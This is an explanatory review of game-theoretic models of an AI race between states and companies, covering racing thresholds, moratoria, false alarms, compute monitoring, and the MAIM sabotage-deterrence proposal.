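With I at 1, D at 100 and π₁ at 0.5, a country that thinks it is one percentage point safer than its rival has a threshold of zero. If it thinks it is ten points safer, the threshold is −18, so it would deploy even if it expected AGI to have negative value for it. When a country thinks it is safer than its rival, a larger D makes it hurry more. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning among AI companies. Elon Musk, for example, presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

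Two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, in which case both will hurry. But by the same formula, a country that thought its rival was ten points safer would have a threshold of 22, which would give it a reason to slow down.

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would slow the race, because it would raise D without changing who wins. It might even speed up the race if each side thought that only the other was careless. But a disaster would probably also make developers less confident in their own systems. In the basic model, a fall in π from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 2 to 10. If the disaster also convinced each country that the other had become more cautious, cutting q from 100 to 90 percent, the threshold would rise to 100.

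### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues seem to contradict Tan. In their model, restraint becomes stable once the shared cost of acceleration, c, exceeds the expected gain from accelerating against a restrained rival (2 in the earlier example).

But the catastrophe term, c, also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival accelerates. A country then gets 6 − c by accelerating and 4 − c by holding back, so it gains 2 by accelerating whether c is 1 or 1,000. The size of c affects the decision only if the rival may hold back, a possibility missing from Tan's comparison. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since countries in the RAND model choose their pace before the race begins.

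*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks how large the risk must be for restraint to become stable. Let victory be worth W, let doom cost X, and let d be the chance that a new superintelligence causes doom. Building one while the rival holds back is worth (1 − d)W − dX, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint if

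**d > W/(W + X).**

If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the risk of doom has to exceed 10 percent for the expected loss from deploying to outweigh the expected gain. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post mentions that Musk and Amodei have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. One reader objected that victory might be worth a great deal to a leader who expected superintelligence to stop them from ageing. If victory were as good as doom is bad, the risk would have to exceed 50 percent.

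The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, so fear of defeat cannot turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make mutual restraint harder to reach. Suppose W is 1, X is 9 and d is 20 percent, and each country has an even chance of winning if both build. If the harm from defeat is 1, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. If the harm is 10, it needs to be more than 81 percent sure. People who stress how terrible it would be to lose may therefore be right that trust will fail, even if they are wrong to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

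The post also assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any others, so only the winner's system can cause doom. If the loser's system could cause it as well, joining the race would make doom more likely, and doom would no longer cancel out of the comparison between joining and staying out. In the same example, with defeat valued at −1, two systems that each carry an independent 20 percent risk have a combined risk of 36 percent. Joining is then worth −3.24 and staying out −2.6, so a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

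Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, no matter how much developers act as if they are in a race. Young (2025) warns in *Who's Driving?* that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes.

### Races with many rounds

Countries can change their pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI brings some profit from ordinary progress in AI. A country may hold back because its rival would otherwise accelerate in every later round.

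Suppose c is 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Until AGI arrives, each country earns 1 per round if both hold back and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. They agree to hold back, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it is worth about 13. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 7.15. The agreement fails when AGI is close because too few rounds are left to punish a cheat.

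Cheap and profitable progress can also discourage restraint while AGI is far away. If the countries make no such threats and each picks one pace for the whole race, accelerating alone can bring higher profits for many rounds. With an advantage of 0.5 per round and a 10 percent chance of AGI, c would have to exceed 6.5 for mutual restraint to be stable. With a 50 percent chance, that threshold would fall to 2.5.

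Philip Root, in a series of models for RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root extends the sabotage game described earlier by adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the contest less stable. Repetition may help less here because a threat to retaliate later has little force if a breakthrough or a strike could end the contest first.

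The last of Root's models adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate on preventing proliferation. Root and Abraham therefore agree that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile, although the countries in Root's models can also attack each other.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's interests

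*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to examine when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose either to race, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and maximise safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, how much of the prize the winner keeps, and how uncertain the technology is.

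Racing against a state that pauses raises an equal rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if technological uncertainty is low. If uncertainty is twice as high, racing raises it only to 68 percent, so speed is less tempting. For two equal states, the paper's formulas give these ranges for C:

| Conditions | Both race | Both pause only if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
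| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Safe loser gets 30% of the value of winning, low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, double the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can be no worse than complete subordination to a rival. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit, which partly explains why their model has a middle range where the outcome depends on trust.

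Unequal states can have a different problem, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Suppose that the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

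A state in this model can reduce the danger by pausing alone, which is why a high enough C stops the race even without trust. If one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the one that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its superintelligence would be safe. The risk of catastrophe therefore falls from 15 percent to about 12 percent, whereas in Tan's model pausing alone does not reduce the risk.

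The weakest part of the model is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the winner's system carries no risk. That is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. A real moratorium might last for years without making superintelligence safe, and a state that badly wanted the prize would find a moratorium less attractive than the model suggests.

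Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move states towards a moratorium. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. Much of this evidence is old, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Polls about extinction also don't show how a government weighs that danger against losing to a rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* provides some evidence from the Chinese side, noting that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech.

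### Slowing down while safety catches up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine whether two companies that care only about profit might slow down, as Amodei has urged, without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of it. The risk may grow with how far ahead that company is.

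This gives the leader much more control over the danger than it has in Tan's model. If the leader pauses, safety research can catch up, and a follower that keeps racing adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. In one equilibrium, the leader goes as far beyond the safe level as it finds worthwhile and then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up.

Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race, but by 5 percent if they slow to the pace of safety research, which moves half as fast. A disaster would end their profits for good, so both would do better by slowing down if racing brought a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year.

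The companies may not choose pacing even when it is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that they race when the risk is low. Both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, and only pacing is an equilibrium at high levels. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But cheating becomes more tempting if a company can hide its progress until deployment, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

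Limited resources can lead companies back to something like the suicide region. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, companies race once the market passes a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies increases total speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

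### How people behave in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a simple version of the race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

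The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

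These patterns came from exploratory analyses, after the data failed to support the original hypotheses. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test Tan's claim about shared catastrophes. In one way this makes the result more troubling, because many players still chose speed even though a private risk cannot cancel out as a shared one does.

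## False alarms and the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress

Players in that laboratory race could see their opponent's last move, but governments have to infer what a rival is doing from satellite images, spies' reports and published test results. They can therefore miss a real danger or react to one that does not exist. Schelling built his second model of surprise attack around these two errors, and in it, unlike in his matrix, each side's fear increases the other's.

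### How one side's precautions frighten the other

An object on a radar screen may be a bomber or a seagull. If the operators demand strong evidence before they raise the alarm, they may miss a real attack, but if they accept weak evidence, their government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Better radar can reduce the risk of both errors, but with any given radar, reducing the risk of one increases the risk of the other.

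Schelling uses R for the warning system's reliability, which is the chance that it recognises a real attack in time to prevent a surprise. B is the chance that a false alarm provokes an attack on an innocent rival. B is a function of R, B = f(R), and increases with it, so a government that wants more reliability has to accept more false alarms. A government may also attack for no good reason, as in the matrix.

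A government that grows more afraid of attack makes its warning system more sensitive, which raises its own B and puts its rival in more danger of a mistaken attack. The rival then makes its own system more sensitive too. A player can therefore become slightly more likely to attack without ever deciding to, whereas a rational player in the matrix either attacked or did not.

Suppose each government adds half a percentage point to its B whenever its rival's B rises by one point. This response slope is then 0.5. If some incident frightens Country 1 into raising its B by one point, Country 2 adds half a point, Country 1 adds another quarter, Country 2 an eighth, and so on. Country 1's total increase is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1.33 points. For any pair of slopes, the initial increase grows by a factor of

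**1/(1 − product of the two slopes).**

| Country 1's slope | Country 2's slope | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If the product reaches 1, each round of fear is at least as large as the one before, and the two governments' fear never settles at a stable level. The last row shows that one calm government is enough to prevent most of the growth, even if its rival is very nervous.

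A slope can also be negative. If Country 2's system becomes more reliable, a mistaken attack by Country 1 is less likely to achieve surprise and so would do Country 1 more harm. That gives Country 1 a reason to be more careful about false alarms, and this reason may outweigh its greater fear of Country 2.

### Why the governments do not simply calm down

Both governments would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive. Suppose that h is 0.5 and each government has a 10 percent chance of attacking for no good reason. Each can do without a warning system, or run one that recognises 90 percent of attacks but has a 5 percent chance of provoking an attack by mistake. Schelling's formula gives these payoffs, Country 1's first:

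| | Country 2: no system | Country 2: warning system |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: no system** | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.71, 0.83 |
| **Country 1: warning system** | 0.83, 0.71 | 0.73, 0.73 |

Two governments deciding whether to adopt warning systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with a system whatever the other does, but when both have one, the chance that nobody attacks falls from 81 to 73 percent.

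In the version that Schelling called a tacit game, each government knows what its rival's equipment can do but not how the rival has set it. An agreement to make the equipment less sensitive would then be hard to enforce, and a war might be the first evidence that one side had cheated. Inspectors can look at a radar station, but the danger depends largely on how long its officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will take in an emergency.

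Switching the systems off also fails if a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If h is 1.2, each system must recognise at least one attack in six, or a rational government will attack even a peaceful rival. Better equipment doesn't always help either. If a new sensor makes it easier to detect more attacks, a government may set it so sensitively that it has more false alarms than before.

A third party makes restraint harder. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. They would be less likely to shoot each other if both were slower to fire, but each also has to guard against burglars. A third country might even deliberately provoke a war with an attack that each rival blames on the other.

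### Warnings in an AI race

A nuclear warning usually concerns missiles or bombers already on their way. A government watching a rival's AI programme would look for earlier and vaguer signs, such as a sudden movement of chips into one project, leading scientists who stop publishing, or evidence that AI systems now do most of the work of designing their successors.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives hypothetical examples of a false alarm and a missed advance. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. If they responded with sabotage, they could start a war over a threat that didn't exist. Or American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China might reach superintelligence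 before the United States could respond.

A false alarm can also lead a government to hurry instead of attacking. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes two cases. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The U.S. Air Force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. The United States had over 1,000 by 1965.

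A government that speeds up because it wrongly thinks it is behind gives its rival a good reason to speed up too, so the mistake can create the danger the government feared.

Time helps because it allows a second look. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance in any month that a rival has made a decisive breakthrough. An intelligence agency recognises 90 percent of real breakthroughs, but in months without one it still raises an alarm 5 percent of the time. Most of its alarms will be false, because breakthroughs are so rare:

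| Evidence | Chance that the breakthrough is real |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 1% |
| One alarm | 15% |
| An alarm, then a second from an independent check | 77% |
| An alarm, then an all-clear from an independent check | 2% |

With one set of numbers in Patell and Guest's game of preventive war, an attack was worthwhile once the adversary put its chance of losing its independence above 20 percent. If a breakthrough were certain to end that independence, the adversary should wait after one alarm, when the chance of a real breakthrough would be 15 percent, and attack after two. A government with no time for a second check would have to decide at 15 percent, uncomfortably close to the threshold. It could make the agency sensitive enough to recognise 99 percent of breakthroughs, but if the false-alarm rate then rose to 20 percent, a single alarm would mean only a 5 percent chance that the breakthrough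 was real.

The second check helps much less if the same mistake can mislead both checks. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, that makes their progress look slower than it is. A false all-clear could be as dangerous as a false alarm, and a government that discovered the deception might stop believing any reassurance.

### Can rivals see enough?

Arnold criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. MAIM requires each state to know when a rival is getting close, and Arnold doubts that states could know this.

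Computing power, chips and data centres are the obvious things to watch, but a better algorithm, architecture or way of learning from data may matter as much and be much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

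A rival also has many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but a published model is evidence of what a company could do some time ago.

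Spying can make matters worse. An agent who gets close enough to measure a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods, so the rival cannot tell whether the agent was sent out of fear, to check on its progress, or to steal. Arnold worries that such suspicions could push each side to attack first.

Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, answered Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. A government that feared for its survival would be tempted to act on doubtful evidence even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage.

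A doctrine of sabotage can affect what happens after a false alarm. A government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel it has to act on evidence it would otherwise have kept checking. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild interventions and escalate only if the rival persists, so that a mistaken first step would do less damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks that fully automated AI research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If the process took six months and a rival noticed it in the first, there would be time for several checks. But a rival that noticed only in the last month would be in much the same position as in Abecassis's scenario, because the time available starts when the rival notices.

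### What counting compute can show

Data centres are large and give off a lot of heat, so a rival can find and count them more easily than it can find a new algorithm. But Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that capability does not follow the amount of computation closely enough for counting chips to be a good warning system.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders tend to overestimate this figure and that many recent gains have come from better algorithms. A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

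backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. One reader replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so its strongest ones might have used more.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss is better. He proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

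Loss would also be a poor warning of a rival's breakthrough, because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In one of Kaplan's examples, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so ranking the two by loss alone would have put them in the wrong order. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so an observer can compare trends between companies but not levels.

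*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much chip counts can miss. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result. The experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the figures for leading models could be quite different.

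Many algorithms help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by four at 10²⁵. A country with few chips would gain little from stealing such a technique. Counting chips can therefore still help identify countries unlikely to lead, but it is much less useful for predicting when a country with plenty of chips, such as the United States or China, will make a breakthrough.

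It also helps to know what a rival's chips are used for, because a data centre that serves millions of customers can look much like one that is training a new model. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set of the company's own figures, but a rival government would have to decide whether to believe them.

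### The view from inside

Public tests of AI models do not solve the problem either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI research, because measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. The tests also mainly cover released models. Kaplan's charts included three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that nobody outside the company could use, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) noted that the November model scored well above the company's best public one. A foreign government that had relied on released models would have underestimated how far ahead Anthropic was.

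Even people with inside access can find it hard to judge an AI developer's progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A foreign intelligence agency with only a few stolen documents would probably do worse.

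Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. Arnold's problem with espionage arises even in this friendlier setting. The information that would best show a rival how fast a company is moving may also help the rival catch up.

### Is ambiguity the main danger?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing with colleagues, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer, provided rivals can follow each other's progress.

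She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate crises and estimate, for example, how a blockade might affect a rival's domestic politics or how the rival might interpret a military exercise. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were dangerous.

Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if the models stay secret. The disclosures of late 2026 make this harder to accept, since important progress can fail to show up in either compute or public tests. Kreps admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it alone becomes transparent, and suggests small, verifiable steps. Without transparency, a faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity but also leave less time to check each alarm. Brundage, in the same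 collection, considers the speed itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Better information does not always make a race safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states with different research capabilities each decide how much capability to give up for safety. Full safety requires giving up one unit. The winner deploys its system, and the less capability it gave up for safety, the more likely the system is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

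How much a lead matters depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If a state outperforms its rival by a tenth of a unit, it wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50.

Seeing a rival's capability can have two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, because doing so is unlikely to change who wins. States that learn they are close have more reason to, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. The second effect is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If a state values its rival's safe victory at only 0.2, compared with 1 for its own, the formulas give these results:

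| Difference in capability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.04 | 95% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that openness could make a race between hostile rivals more dangerous, but they assumed that luck plays no part in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes the race safer when luck matters more. In the example they plot, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m, which rises as luck matters less, is above 6.

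In their model, a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is the safest kind, or at least never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. Without that knowledge, neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help it. Keeping both states ignorant is hardly a practical policy, since a developer has to test its own models.

History has examples of both effects in the model. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans saw that the race was close, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and South Africa's secrecy might have failed if its rivals had been better at spying.

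Being far behind may also be less calming than the model suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technologies, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a larger gap makes the race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high. None of these models includes the possibility of the laggard attacking the leader's programme, though it might do so on learning how far behind it is.

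The effect of openness on an AI race could change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and American and British officials had a better idea of what extra effort would achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. If AGI development follows the same course, the openness that Kreps recommends would do the most good early, while nobody is sure what works. Near the end, openness might be most dangerous if it proved to the United States and China that they were only weeks apart.

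## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that learned its rival was weeks from superintelligence might want to stop the project without starting a major war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that Arnold criticised, would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. States that expect their rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance have less reason to make one. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

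Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this partly as a forecast. They expect great powers to interfere even without a written doctrine, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the means to do so already exist. Leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years.

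MAIM is also a recommendation. Its proponents want governments to tell each other which AI projects would provoke a response, keep discussing these limits, and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They also want governments not to protect their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. A state would start with milder responses to give its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

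### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM has a similar name to mutual assured destruction but relies on a different kind of deterrence. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and cannot undo it. The threat works because the attacker would lose more than it gained, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop the harm before it happens, which is deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage preemption, but most of it would be preventive.

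Mazarr, who criticised MAIM in an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, thinks the strategy gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable act to respond to, certainty about who committed it, and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They think MAIM lacks four of the seven, and that it is unclear whether it has the other three.

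Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who the saboteur is, because a government that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason not to start it. That seems right, but they also want to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Although covert sabotage is the least provocative response on the ladder, it is the hardest to use as a warning, because the rival may think that its equipment failed or blame the wrong country.

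MAIM still has to meet the ordinary conditions for deterrence. David Abecassis lists seven in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most concern whether there is a clear red line and whether the threatening state is able and willing to act when a rival crosses it. The rival also needs some assurance that it will be left alone if it stops, a condition Abecassis does not list.

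### A recognisable red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. This threshold is more specific than "superintelligence", and it is the activity most likely to turn a small lead into a large one.

Abecassis objects that a government that waited for this point would be reacting almost as late as possible. It would also struggle to tell when a rival had reached it. A company might give AI 70 percent of its research work, then 80, then 90, without any single step that justified an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, because AI agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

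A government also cannot easily forbid dangerous progress while allowing the rest. A model that gets better at ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after the main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance and would face the observation problems that Arnold describes.

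Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has defined what a pilot would have to do to get shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

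Both examples involve acts that a state can easily avoid. Russia, for instance, can run its economy without flying through NATO airspace. But AI companies want to automate AI research, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves observe that most leading companies are planning for it. An ambiguous threat against something a rival already intends to do is more likely to lead to a clash, because the rival will keep testing how far it can go.

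Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Violations would then be easier to see, and states would have more time to respond. But an early line would delay useful AI, so states would give up more by accepting it. They would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

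Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and add verification later. This avoids the circularity only if the spies can see enough to make the first threats credible.

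### A lasting ability to disrupt

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either the United States or China could do enough damage, because they think neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, since developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and rebuild lost equipment. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis admits this is a small sample.

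A simple calculation shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, holding back is worth 0, and a bid that fails because of sabotage costs 5 in wasted investment. If q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the state should hold back only when

100(1 − q) − 5q < 0,

which means that q must be above 95 percent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make the objection stronger by pointing out that a state that stops voluntarily also loses its programme. If a failed bid is no worse than stopping, the state should try however small its chance of success.

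The saboteurs could also threaten wider attacks. If these raised the rival's loss on a failed project from 5 to 105, a 49 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it. But MAIM would then rely on punishment as well as denial, which would make the risk of war much greater. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on both.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can still work when a rival continues its project. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it refused every request for talks and inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. These aims are more modest and more plausible than preventing superintelligence. But if the lower steps of the ladder failed, a state would still have to decide whether to risk a war.

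A delay can also be valuable in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, rather than speeding them up as a race does. If each expected the other to sabotage a sudden leap, neither would gain much by rushing. A saboteur that delayed its rival while continuing its own programme would just be trying to win the race.

For deterrence to last, states must also remain able to sabotage each other's projects. Security at AI companies will probably improve, especially if governments take over or support the leading projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become "dangerously unstable". A state could then no longer start with a small act of sabotage and wait for a response.

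For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests that the United States could deliberately stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see its projects and disrupt them without bombs. It could also build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Security one level below the highest should still keep out ordinary thieves, but a rival that can get in to disrupt a model may also be able to steal it.

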